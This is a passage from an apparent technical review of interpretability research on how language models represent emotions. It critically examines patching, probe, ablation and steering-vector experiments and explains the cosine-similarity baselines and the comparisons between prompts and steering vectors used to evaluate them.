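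If a "shift" means any increase in the probability of the source emotion, a simpler explanation is that this probability has more room to rise when the two texts express different emotions. A model reading a grief vignette may already give "grief" a probability of 90%, so a second grief text can't raise it much. "Rage" might start at 1%, so almost any trace of a rage text would raise it. Patches between different emotions would then succeed more often even if they transferred only the category. The right baseline would also be closer to 50% than to the 12.5% that Keeman uses.

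The difference between matching and mismatched pairs may be due to chance. For each model in the table, seven of the eight matching pairs (87.5%) and all 17 mismatched pairs succeeded, leaving one failure in 25. If every pair were equally likely to fail, the failure would be among the matching pairs with probability 8/25, or 32%. Keeman acknowledges that the estimates are imprecise but points out that all six models show the same pattern. This agreement is weaker evidence if the models received the same pairs, because one awkward text could cause a failure in each of them.

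The depth of the patches is another problem for Keeman's interpretation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, both kinds of patch worked best at layer 26 of 32. Tak and colleagues found that copying the residual stream this late transfers the source's answer, because the model has largely determined the emotion by then. It would be surprising if the same operation transferred only a general signal and the model computed the category in the last few layers.

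The 17 answers would largely settle whether the model received the emotion category, since an answer of "rage" rather than "grief" would show that it had. Patches from neutral texts would also help, because they should not improve the answers if the improvement comes from emotional charge.

The probes detect that a text is emotional earlier and more reliably than they identify the emotion, which offers some independent support for a general signal. Keeman found a similar gap when running an off-the-shelf classifier on the larger set of scenes in *AIPsy-Affect*. The classifier rated the emotional scenes as more emotional than their neutral counterparts but identified the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, mostly predicting disgust. However, two categories are easier to tell apart than eight, so one mechanism that gradually refines its answer could produce the same results.

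### Information that is present but barely used

Both patching studies also removed parts of the model. In the small Llama model, Keeman found that switching off the attention output of layer 9 reduced accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on vignettes. In the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, switching off a single attention layer almost never reduced accuracy by more than 20%. Larger models seem to have several ways of reaching the answer, so a component can contribute to the answer without being necessary for it.

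The same applies to directions. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 1) for every positive tweet and (−1, −1) for every negative one, and the later layers compute

s = 0.1 x₁ + 0.9 x₂

The model answers "positive" if s is above zero. A probe that reads only x₁ is right every time, because x₁ contains all the information needed. But removing x₁ changes s only from 1 to 0.9, or from −1 to −0.9, so no answer changes. If the weights were 0.5 and 0.5, removing x₁ would still change no answers, even though the model relied on both coordinates equally. So when removing a direction has little effect, the model may make little use of it, or another direction may supply the same information.

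In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They derived directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude and fear, from labelled Reddit comments. Each direction is the mean for one emotion minus the average of the other seven, so the eight directions add up to zero and span at most seven dimensions. They then asked the models whether tweets were positive or negative.

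| Accuracy on tweets | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe using only the emotion directions | 88.66% | 90.70% |
| Probe using the whole activation | 91.70% | 93.46% |
| Model's own answers | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| The same, after removing seven random dimensions | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| The same, after removing part of the emotion directions | 84.00% | 85.94% |
| The same, after removing all of the emotion directions | 77.83% | 77.83% |

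The emotion directions contain nearly as much information about sentiment as the whole activation does. Yet removing part of them reduced performance by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random dimensions did. Neither figure comes from deleting the directions completely.

The researchers had a good reason for removing only part. Deleting all of the emotion directions changes the activations much more than deleting seven random ones. In the smaller model, it took away 4.66% of the squared length, compared with 0.77%, and in the larger one 8.10%, compared with 0.35%. A larger disturbance could reduce accuracy whatever it contained. Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction β of the emotional component, chosen so that both changes were the same size:

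h′ = h − βPh

where P projects an activation onto the emotion directions. The squared size of the change is proportional to β², so on average β must have been roughly √(0.77/4.66) ≈ 0.41 in the smaller model and √(0.35/8.10) ≈ 0.21 in the larger one. More than half of the emotional component was still there in one model, and about four fifths in the other.

Full removal lowered accuracy by 9.33 and 9.67 points, compared with 0.78 and 0.46 when random dimensions were removed. The models evidently use something in these directions, but it is uncertain how much of the loss is due to emotion. A useful control would be to remove seven directions that account for as much of the activation but are taken from an unrelated property of the texts, such as their topic.

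Another possibility is that the models use sentiment in general. Khan and colleagues computed a sentiment direction from labelled tweets and found that 57% to 59% of its squared length lay within the space of the emotion directions, so deleting the emotion directions also deletes that much of the sentiment direction.

Even after full removal, the models were right about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the rest of the sentiment direction. The researchers also changed activations in only one layer, near the middle of the model, and only at the tweet's own tokens. Attention might already have carried the sentiment to later tokens, including the one where the model produces its answer. The loss of 9 points may therefore understate how much the models rely on emotion directions across all layers and tokens.

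The best evidence for unused information comes from a different experiment, in which Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's own preference between "positive" and "negative", then added the tweet's position along each emotion direction. The additions raised accuracy from 85.88% to 92.14% in the smaller model and from 92.48% to 94.03% in the larger one. If the models' answers had already reflected all of that information, the additions shouldn't have helped. On Amazon reviews, without retraining, the same additions raised accuracy by half a point in one model and lowered it by 0.3 points in the other, so part of the benefit was specific to tweets.

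The removal results were also weaker on film reviews, where the additional loss from partial removal was 0.66 and 0.57 points. Neither figure remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A review can praise a film's script without expressing much emotion, which may explain the difference.

Steering made these directions look more important than removal did. The researchers used neutral text to clean the emotion directions, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did, and subtracted the average of the unpleasant emotions from the average of the pleasant ones. Adding the result shifted the models' preference between "positive" and "negative" on tweets almost as much as adding the sentiment direction. So a direction can strongly affect an answer when added, even though the model gets most answers right without it. Successful steering with an emotion vector is therefore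 weak evidence that emotional text normally works through that vector.

### A larger effect, measured by a probe

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports much larger losses from removing a single valence direction. Deleting it at every layer and token lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 points in a Llama model and by 15.8 and 37.2 points in two Qwen3 models. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point.

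However, Radwan measured the accuracy of a probe trained on the unaltered activations, not the accuracy of the models' answers. Deleting a valence direction should hurt a probe that relies on it, even if the model doesn't. In the worst case, the probe's accuracy fell to 50.46%. The sentiment information might have disappeared, or the deletion might have moved the activations to one side of the probe's threshold, so that it gave nearly every review the same label. Retraining the probe after the deletion would distinguish the two.

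The steering results suggest that the probe's accuracy doesn't predict the model's behaviour well. Deleting the direction did the most damage in a Qwen model, but adding it had no detectable effect on the sentiment of text Qwen models generated.

### From naming an emotion to replying

None of these experiments asked a model to express an emotion, so they are most relevant to prompts that describe emotional situations. Keeman's probe results show that such a prompt doesn't have to name an emotion for the model to represent one. The experiments provide little evidence about emotional appeals. For emotion instructions, the closest removal test is by Wang and colleagues, who switched off neurons and attention heads but measured only an internal score.

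The question also affects what the model has to represent. When a prompt ends with "Which emotion is this? Answer:", information about the emotion has to reach the last token for the model to name it. When a user who has lost a passport asks for advice on phone contracts, the model doesn't have to name an emotion. The fear could be represented only at the words about the passport, or also at the Assistant colon in the form that Sofroniew and colleagues found for the other speaker's emotions. The middle layers that matter for naming an emotion might play a different role in the reply.

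We also can't tell from a changed label how the model would behave. If a fear vector makes a model label a cobbler's emotion "fear", it has changed the model's report about the cobbler, but it may not have changed the tone or advice of a reply.

The methods would transfer well to replies. Researchers could run the phone-contract question once with a panicked message about the passport and once with a calm one, then copy the activations at the Assistant colon from the panicked run into the calm run. If the recommendation changed, they could repeat the patch after removing the component along the fear vector from the copied activations. If the recommendation then returned to the original, the panic would have affected the choice through that direction. If it stayed changed, the fear vector would fail to capture at least part of the message's effect.

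## Vectors from different sources: when low similarity goes with similar effects

A fear vector might miss part of a panicked message's effect because the message and steering create different states, or because the vector came from the wrong kind of text. Researchers have taken emotion vectors from instructions, stories, Reddit comments and photographs of faces, and two vectors for the same emotion in the same model can have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Some of these dissimilar vectors still steer the model almost equally well. We can conclude little from a mismatch between a prompt and a vector until we know how much vectors for the same emotion differ.

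### Source text and readout

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much a vector's origin matters for steering. They always added vectors in the same way, but recorded activations on three kinds of text: a prompt requesting a behaviour, the same prompt followed by an answer that showed the behaviour, or the answer alone. From each text they took either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens.

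They tried to produce 20 behaviours in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eleven were mentions of ordinary things such as cats or coffee, and seven were styles, including happy and angry ones. The last two were refusing and giving nonsensical answers. A judge model counted a reply as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still readable. The table gives average success rates, weighting the four groups of behaviours equally.

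| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source was more than twice as successful as the worst. Answers alone did worst, although they consist entirely of the desired behaviour. Ye and colleagues think this is because a good steering vector represents what the model is about to do. The last token of a prompt captures this, while activations on a finished answer mostly reflect what the model has already written. Averaging over prompt and answer still works fairly well, perhaps because a model halfway through an angry reply is also about to continue it.

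To test this explanation, the researchers used tasks such as giving the antonym of "big", which the model finishes as soon as it writes "small". Vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors from texts that included it. The researchers also took the vectors from prompts with answers and removed their component along a direction taken from just before an answer, which lowered the success rate by 8 to 22 percentage points. A fair control would remove a different direction that accounts for as much of the vector.

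The success rates are best cases, because the researchers tried different layers and strengths and kept the best result for each source. Most of the behaviours did not involve emotion, so the ranking might differ for happy and angry styles alone.

Wang and colleagues took their Llama vectors from the last token of a prompt with an instruction, which is the best combination in the table. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over stories, which is closest to the worst combination. Their vectors still steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 well, so the ranking isn't universal. However, a researcher might compare a prompt's effect at the colon after "Assistant" with a vector averaged over finished stories. The colon comes just before a reply, whereas the story text is already written. This difference could lower the cosine similarity even if the prompt and the vector represented the same emotion.

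### Vectors from stories and from faces

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, compared sources that differ much more. A vision-language model turns an image into a series of tokens, each with its own residual stream, so researchers can take emotion vectors from images as they do from text. The study covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models with about 8 billion parameters. The texts were stories written by three different models. The images were photographs of faces from the AffectNet and RAF-DB collections, and generated portraits and scenes.

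The researchers computed the vectors by Sofroniew and colleagues' method, averaging over image tokens instead of story tokens for the images.

Within each model, text and image vectors for the same emotion had an average cosine between 0.15 and 0.31, depending on the sources. The change from text to images is only part of the reason these values are low, since vectors from two image collections also had cosines of just 0.30 to 0.68. Vectors from two sets of stories, written to the same recipe by different models, had cosines just under 0.7, so less than half of one vector's squared length lay along the other.

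The researchers then tested whether a text vector could replace an image vector. They showed a model a face and asked "How does this person feel?", with the answer starting "They feel". At every image token, they added an emotion vector half as long as the average activation. The table shows the results for AffectNet faces, using vectors from AffectNet and from stories written by Qwen3-VL. In each pair of numbers, the first is the change in the log-probability of the word for the added emotion, and the second is the average change for the other five emotion words.

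| Model | Cosine of text and image vectors | Image vector | Text vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.25 | +4.96, −1.43 | +4.77, −1.09 | +0.19, +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.24 | +2.19, −0.52 | +1.88, −0.36 | +0.11, +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.20 | +1.29, −0.19 | +1.20, −0.23 | +0.02, −0.02 |

In Qwen3-VL, either the text vector or the image vector typically made the emotion word over 100 times as likely. On the RAF-DB faces, the text vectors had a slightly larger effect than the image vectors in all three models. Random vectors of the same length and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors had very little effect.

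The effects may look more alike than they would at lower strengths. In Qwen3-VL, making the image vector five times as strong only tripled its effect, from 1.66 to 4.96. When effects level off like this, a weaker vector can have nearly as large an effect as a stronger one.

The similar effects probably don't arise only because both kinds of vector promote the same emotion word. The researchers added the vectors at the image tokens, so attention had to carry their effect to the end of the text, where the model predicts the emotion word. Steering towards fear or anger with image vectors also made Qwen3-VL more likely to choose "dangerous" over "safe". The effects were fairly specific to emotion, since steering changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of the photographs and its answer about gender for 2%.

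But the effects weren't specific to the person in the photograph. Steering still had around 70% of its effect when the question was about how the assistant or an absent third party felt. Like the story vectors in Claude, these vectors seem to represent an emotion that can apply to anyone. The experiment shows that they change how a model reads a face and what it reports about others' feelings, but it doesn't test whether the model's own choices reflect the emotion.

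### How dissimilar vectors can have the same effect

Suppose the text vector for fear is (1, 2, 0) and the image vector is (1, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 0.2. If only the first coordinate affects later layers, the two vectors have the same effect. The second coordinate might represent features of frightening stories, such as darkness or whispering, and the third might represent features of frightened faces.

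Qwen3-VL provides a real example of such surplus content. Halfway through the model's layers, the anger vector from AffectNet promoted the Chinese words for "suit" and "father and son", perhaps because many of the angry faces belong to men in formal clothes. At the later layer used for steering, the vector promoted words such as "brutal" instead.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that, in general, many different steering vectors have nearly the same effect on a model's output, and that changing a vector in directions perpendicular to it makes little difference. We therefore can't determine from behaviour alone which of these vectors, if any, matches the state that a prompt produces.

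Xing and colleagues looked for the part of the vectors that produces their effects. They aligned the three models' activations, averaged the vectors for each emotion over all models and sources, and took the space spanned by the differences among the six averages, which has at most five dimensions. They then split each of Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into a part inside this shared space and a part outside it.

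On average, these vectors had a cosine of about 0.77 with their inside parts, so roughly 60% of their squared length was shared. Adding only the inside part raised the log-probability of the emotion word by 5.14, slightly more than the 4.96 for the whole vector. Adding only the outside part, which made up the other 40% or so, raised it by just 0.68, as we would expect if dissimilar vectors work through a shared component. But the experiment split only image vectors. Completing the argument would require showing that story vectors also lose most of their effect without the shared part.

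The relations among emotions were also partly the same in the text and image vectors. The researchers fitted a rotation that mapped the text vectors for five emotions onto the corresponding image vectors, then applied it to the sixth. For AffectNet and the generated images, the average cosine between the rotated sixth vector and its image counterpart was between 0.29 and 0.53. One emotion had to be left out of the fit because six vectors are easy to match in 4,096 dimensions. A rotation fitted to all six gave an average cosine of 0.86 even when random vectors replaced the image vectors.

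The relations were much less similar for RAF-DB, whose disgust vector is close to its happiness vector. The cosine for the sixth emotion was only 0.08 to 0.21, and five of the nine comparisons were not clearly better than with shuffled labels. Yet text vectors steered the models' reading of RAF-DB faces at least as strongly as RAF-DB's own vectors did. Two sets of vectors can therefore have similar effects even when their directions and internal relations match poorly.

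In the removal test, the researchers deleted the space spanned by the six image vectors from Qwen3-VL's image tokens. The model's accuracy in recognising emotions fell from 98.6% to 78.1% on AffectNet and from 99.3% to 81.4% on RAF-DB. Removing a random space with the same number of dimensions left accuracy at about 99%. The model evidently uses something in this space, but it also has other information to rely on, since its accuracy stayed well above the 14% or so expected from guessing among the seven possible answers. As in Khan and colleagues' tests on tweets, the random control matches the number of dimensions but not necessarily the size of the change to the tokens.

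This test removed directions taken from images, so it doesn't show whether recognition depends on the part they share with text. Removing the space spanned by the *story* vectors while the model processes an image of a face would test that directly. If the model could still recognise frightened faces, recognition wouldn't depend on the story vectors' directions, though adding those vectors could still have effects similar to showing a frightened face.

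### Replications with other texts

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't release code, but other groups have rebuilt their method for open-weight models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) did so for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. The researchers then extracted vectors from each model using both sets of stories, to separate the model's influence from that of the stories.

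They found valence in all four combinations of model and story collection. In the best layer, the first principal component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second component's best correlations with arousal were 0.17 and 0.21 with the stories by Apertus, and 0.45 and 0.41 with those by Gemma. Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference probably comes from the stories rather than the models. Xing and colleagues found a similar gap in their vision-language models, where the arousal correlation averaged 0.28 with one set of stories and 0.80 with another, though they tested only six emotions.

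A failure to match an emotional prompt along an arousal axis could therefore reflect the choice of stories. The choice of layer also matters. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the layers. In Gemma, the correlation peaked before the middle and then fell sharply, although the relations among the emotions remained similar from layer to layer. Gemma probably still represented valence in the later layers, but it was no longer the main way the vectors differed.

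Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the overall arrangement of emotions doesn't depend on the stories. They compared layers with each other within each collection of stories and noted that the patterns from the two collections looked alike. But they didn't directly compare the vectors from the two collections or test whether the vectors steer the models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reuses Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion words and story topics, so it tests the method on a new model more than on a new kind of text.

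In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) report much closer agreement between sources. They took vectors for six emotions from tweets, dialogues, people's descriptions of events, and scenarios written by a language model. Vectors from the different data sets became similar in the middle and later layers of a Llama and a Gemma model, although some pointed in opposite directions in Gemma's early layers.

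The vectors were also largely interchangeable as probes. Each test used two texts, only one of which expressed the target emotion, and a probe was correct if that text had the larger projection, so guessing would give 50%. In Llama, vectors from the written scenarios identified anger in event descriptions 91% of the time, the same as vectors from the descriptions themselves. For fear in tweets, a vector from a different source scored 77.5%, compared with 72.5% for the vector from tweets. These figures come from the best layer in each case.

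This agreement may partly come from the shared prompt, which asked the model to identify the emotion in every text. In the later layers, the model is preparing to name the emotion, so a tweet and a dialogue about fear should look similar there even if the model processed them differently in earlier layers. A related experiment by Maheswaran and Desarkar supports this explanation, as it found that the later layers carry much more information about emotion when the prompt asks for it. A classifier could identify a tweet's emotion from Llama's last layers about 54% of the time when the prompt contained only the tweet, and about 80% of the time when the prompt also asked for the emotion.

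### When a high cosine is misleading

Shared wording can make two activations similar even if they prepare the model to do different things. Ye and colleagues showed this with prompts that led up to a target word. One prompt gave an instruction and several sample answers, all about dogs, and ended with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They compared the activation at the last token of each full prompt with the activation at the same token when the model saw only the ending. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.82 in Qwen, although in the example only the full prompt made "dog" the obvious next word.

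In Gemma, vectors made by averaging the activations for the full prompts succeeded 28.8% of the time. Subtracting the activations for the endings raised this to 86.3%, while subtracting ordinary contrasting examples instead gave 60.1%. This is a reason to compare an emotion vector with the change an emotional prompt causes in the activation, rather than with the whole activation, most of which would be there without the emotion.

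The same concern applies to *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), which found average cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 between emotions in synthetic text and in human-written text in five languages. The paper compared the average activation for each emotion, which may still include much that all emotional text has in common. If anger in one data set also had a cosine of 0.9 with joy in another, the high values would reveal little about anger. Linear classifiers in the space derived from the synthetic text identified emotions in the human-written text only 39% to 47% of the time, so the close match in direction didn't make the emotions easy to tell apart.

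### What to compare a cosine with

The usual baseline for cosine similarity is chance. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) explains that the cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so the cosine of 0.25 between text and image vectors in Qwen3-VL is 16 standard deviations above zero. As with the speech model's anger vectors, though, the cosine with vectors for other emotions is a stricter baseline.

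The upper reference shouldn't be 1 either, because every vector is estimated from a limited number of examples. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to split the data in half, compute the direction from each half and take the cosine between the two. If that cosine is only 0.6, a similar cosine between a prompt's direction and a steering vector isn't evidence of a mismatch.

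We can also estimate how much noise lowers the cosine between two different directions. If the two halves of a data set give a cosine of r, and the noise in each half is independent, the estimate from all of the data has a reliability of

R = 2r / (1 + r)

The expected cosine between directions a and b is then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R(a) × R(b))

Suppose the halves agree at 0.9 for a fear vector from many stories, but only at 0.3 for the shift caused by a small set of panicked messages. The reliabilities are then 0.95 and 0.46, and the square root of their product is 0.66. Dividing an observed cosine of 0.33 by 0.66 gives an estimated true cosine of about 0.5.

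Sample size therefore matters, and a common way of checking whether a sample is large enough overstates how similar vectors from separate samples would be. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples. For most of its 36 data sets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9. But those 100 pairs were among the 500, so the two vectors shared some of their noise. If the noise in different pairs is independent, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference implies a cosine of only about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

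Random halves contain the same writers, topics or voices, which can inflate the similarity between their vectors. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* avoids this in its speech model by giving each half different speakers. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions came from shared speakers. Steering worked for sadness, whose vector was clearly separate from those of the other emotions, but not for emotions whose vectors from the two halves had a cosine only 0.01 to 0.05 higher than their cosine with the nearest other emotion.

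For emotional prompts, the equivalent split would put different topics and writers in each half. If panic about a lost passport and panic about a medical result cause shifts with a cosine similarity of only 0.3, we shouldn't expect either shift to match a fear vector from stories much better than that.

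## Whether one fixed vector can reproduce what a prompt does

Even a perfectly estimated fear vector might not match the effect of a panicked message, because steering usually adds the same vector at every token of every text. A prompt's effect on the activations can differ from one story to another, and it can be much larger at one word of a reply than at the next. This difference alone produces some mismatch, whichever emotion the vector represents.

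### Exact matches and close ones

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost never produces activations that exactly match those from any prompt. Because vocabulary and context length are finite, there are finitely many prompts, and each gives one activation at a given token and layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Over the random weights that training starts from, the probability that adding a vector to one of these activations produces another is zero. The proof covers vectors computed as the difference between two averages, as most emotion vectors are. Even if a researcher chose a vector to match a prompt's activation at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

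This result tells us little about emotion, because the proof builds on an earlier finding that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation either. "Always reply in anger" and "Reply angrily every time" also produce different activations, so the lack of an exact match doesn't distinguish steering from a change of wording. The distance between the activations is what matters, and Mishra and colleagues leave that for future work.

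They also added a vector for an "evil" persona to the activations of three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then searched for prompts that would produce the same activations. At each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary. This recovered the original text from unsteered activations but failed at the first token of every steered prompt. However, the search was limited to prompts of the original length, with nothing before the first token, so it could not have found an instruction to be evil followed by the same question. Other searches that allowed added text also failed to reproduce steered activations, but any search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

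### Five maps from one prompt to another

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied what kind of change a prompt makes. They gave three language models the same texts under two different questions and looked for a rule that turns the activations under one question into the activations under the other. One of their data sets has 1,920 short stories, 30 for each combination of eight emotions and eight topics. For example, a story combining fear and health describes someone waiting nervously in an examination room. The models read every story once with "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?"

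At each layer, the researchers took the activation h at the last token of the input and fitted five maps, each of which includes the previous one as a special case:

| Map | Formula | What it can do to distances between stories |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + b | Nothing |
| Rotation with scaling | b + c(h − a)Q | Multiply them all by the same factor |
| Axis scaling | b + (h − a)QD | Stretch or shrink each coordinate separately |
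| Affine | b + (h − a)M | Stretch or shrink along any direction |
| Nonlinear | b + g(h − a) | Change them differently in different regions |

In the first row, b is the average activation under the emotion question minus the average under the topic question. In the other rows, a and b are these two averages. Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), c is a single number, D scales each coordinate by its own factor, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network. The same map has to work for every story. The researchers fitted it on four fifths of the stories and measured the share of the squared change it explained in the rest.

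The shift explained the largest share in every group of prompt pairs tested. Its share was dominant in the early layers and still substantial in the later ones, where the more flexible maps added more. After the shift, the affine map contributed most, followed by rotation, while axis scaling and the nonlinear map added little.

Ordinary steering is also a shift, so this result might seem to show that a fixed vector can do most of what a prompt does. But a shift moves every story by the same amount. For any two stories with activations h and k,

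(h + b) − (k + b) = h − k

so their distance stays the same.

Suppose activations have three coordinates, for topic, emotion and the question asked. Under the topic question, a joyful career story is at (4, 1, 0), a frightening career story at (4, −1, 0), a joyful travel story at (−4, 1, 0) and a frightening travel story at (−4, −1, 0). Under the emotion question, the same four stories are at (1, 4, 10), (1, −4, 10), (−1, 4, 10) and (−1, −4, 10). Switching from the topic question to the emotion question produces a squared change of 9 + 9 + 100 = 118 for each story. A fixed shift of (0, 0, 10) accounts for 100 of this, or 85%.

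Yet the shift leaves the two career stories 2 apart and the two joyful stories 8 apart, when those distances should be reversed. The stories still cluster by topic, as they did before anyone asked about emotion. The 15% that the shift misses contains the whole change in the distances between stories. Rotating the stories and scaling them all equally wouldn't help, because the pairs that were closest would still be closest.

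In this example, axis scaling would solve the problem by shrinking the topic coordinate to a quarter of its size and stretching the emotion coordinate fourfold. It fails if topic and emotion are each spread over several coordinates. If topic differences lie along (1, 1) and emotion differences along (1, −1), stretching either coordinate stretches both kinds of difference equally. Rotating first doesn't fix this, because the axis-scaling map has no second rotation to turn the result back. An affine map can stretch emotion and shrink topic whatever their directions.

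Cheng and Kriegeskorte averaged their results over models and over data sets that also included images. The affine map was the first to come close to the arrangement under the second question. Axis scaling helped but fell clearly short, and the nonlinear map was only slightly better than the affine one. They conclude that prompts mix dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so the affine map may have succeeded just by amplifying the relevant differences along directions that axis scaling couldn't isolate.

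The map for the emotion question also doesn't depend much on the question's wording. In the Llama model, maps fitted to three paraphrases predicted the activations for the original question about as well as a map fitted to the original itself, except in the earliest layers. Maps fitted to the stories transferred less well to passages in different writing styles, where the shift explained much less in the deeper layers. So a vector estimated from one kind of text can lose some accuracy on another, even when the two prompts stay the same.

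### Inserting the mapped state

To test whether the maps capture what matters for the answer, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model with the first question, replaced one layer's activation at the last token with the map's output, and let the model continue. They checked the output for keywords that answered the second question. To see how well a perfect map would do, they also inserted the real activation from the second question. This still differs from asking the second question, because the activations at earlier tokens come from the run with the first.

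The shift alone changed many answers, and each richer map brought them closer to the reference. The published examples use images rather than stories. When the original question was whether there were people in an image and the target question was how many, the model gave the same number with the shift as with the real activation for four of the five example images with people. When the original question was instead "What is 2+2?", the shift led the model to answer "two" for six of seven images, including two with nobody in them and one with five people. After rotation with scaling, it got those three right.

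The shift made the model answer with a number of people, but not with the number of people in that image. Looking for people presumably leaves information about them in a form that counting can use, whereas doing arithmetic doesn't. An emotion vector might similarly make a model more inclined to answer fearfully without making it use the parts of the conversation that a frightened person would focus on.

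Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested only one layer and one token at a time. Their prompts also asked the models to identify either an emotion or a topic, but never to express an emotion. An instruction such as "Always reply in anger" might need less rearrangement, since a model can sound angry without sorting events by the emotion they convey.

### A different push at each token

The maps compare activations at one token in different texts, but a prompt's effect also varies within a single reply. Heyman and Vandeputte write this effect as a separate intervention at each token. It reduces to ordinary steering under two assumptions. The first is that every shift lies along one direction z, so that at token i

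shift(i) = c(i) z

The second assumption is that c(i) is the same for every token, so it becomes the constant α. This is clearly false for the prompts studied. Prompts requesting sycophancy had their strongest effects at sentence markers and at "branching points", where the reply could become more or less sycophantic.

If a panicked message works in the same way, its effect on advice about phone contracts might be concentrated at the few tokens where the model chooses a contract. The average effect over the whole reply could then be close to zero even though the panic had determined which contract the model recommended.

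*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that an added prompt affects later tokens through attention, whereas steering that continues during the reply also changes the activations at each new token directly. The paper therefore compares a prompt at the end of the input with steering at the final input token. Wang and colleagues similarly added their anger and sadness vectors only at the last token of the user's message, while Sun and colleagues steered every token.

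Heyman and Vandeputte drop the second assumption and let the activation itself determine how strongly to steer:

h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

The vector w and the number b set the strength at each token, and the max keeps it from going negative. The researchers trained w, b and z on answers the model had given under a prompt, to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. They also trained versions that add a fixed vector, and versions that intervene at every layer instead of one.

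A judge model scored the answers out of 100 for how strongly they expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate), and the table shows the averaged scores. Because stronger steering makes text less coherent, the comparison uses the strength at which steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones.

| Method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
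| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with token-specific strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The usual kind of steering vector, a single fixed one, worked much less well than these prompts, but a set of fixed vectors, one for each layer, worked about as well. Varying the steering strength from token to token helped when the researchers steered at one layer, but made little difference when they steered at all of them.

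This works for traits but not for every instruction. On formatting instructions, such as writing without commas, the training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones for several types. One direction per layer apparently isn't enough for those. An emotion instruction seems more like a request for a trait than a ban on commas, but nobody in this work tested one.

### How close the activations are

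Similar scores don't guarantee similar activations, so Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the relative error

|prompt's shift − steering's shift| / |prompt's shift|

Leaving the model unsteered gives an error of 1, and a perfect match gives 0. For sycophancy in the smaller Llama model, steering at one layer gave an error above 1 at that layer, so by this measure the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered ones were.

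That doesn't necessarily mean the vector pointed the wrong way. Suppose steering adds 2 at every token, in exactly the prompt's direction. The relative error is 0.5 at a token where the prompt adds 4, but 3 at a token where the prompt adds only 0.5. The average is 1.75, entirely because the strengths differ.

The error fell below 1 in later layers. Ten layers after the intervention, the effect of adding the same vector at every token had begun to resemble the prompt's effect, which varies across tokens. The later layers seem to reduce part of the mismatch, so comparing a prompt with an emotion vector only at the layer where the vector is added would exaggerate the difference between their effects.

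The versions trained at every layer came much closer to the prompted activations. As a baseline, Heyman and Vandeputte used the differences between the activations produced by five equivalent instructions for the same trait. From layer 10 onwards, the version with token-specific strength was closer to the prompted activations than those five sets of activations were to each other. This is impressive, but the baseline is fairly easy to beat because the vectors were trained on data from all five instructions and so probably reproduce something like their average effect. If the five effects differ from a common core in unrelated directions, their average is about 0.63 times as far from each effect as the effects are from one another.

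The result most relevant to emotion vectors is that the fixed and token-specific versions added vectors with low cosine similarity at the same layer, even though both versions produced activations close to the prompted ones. Vectors from different source texts can also have similar effects despite being dissimilar, but these two sets came from the same prompts and answers.

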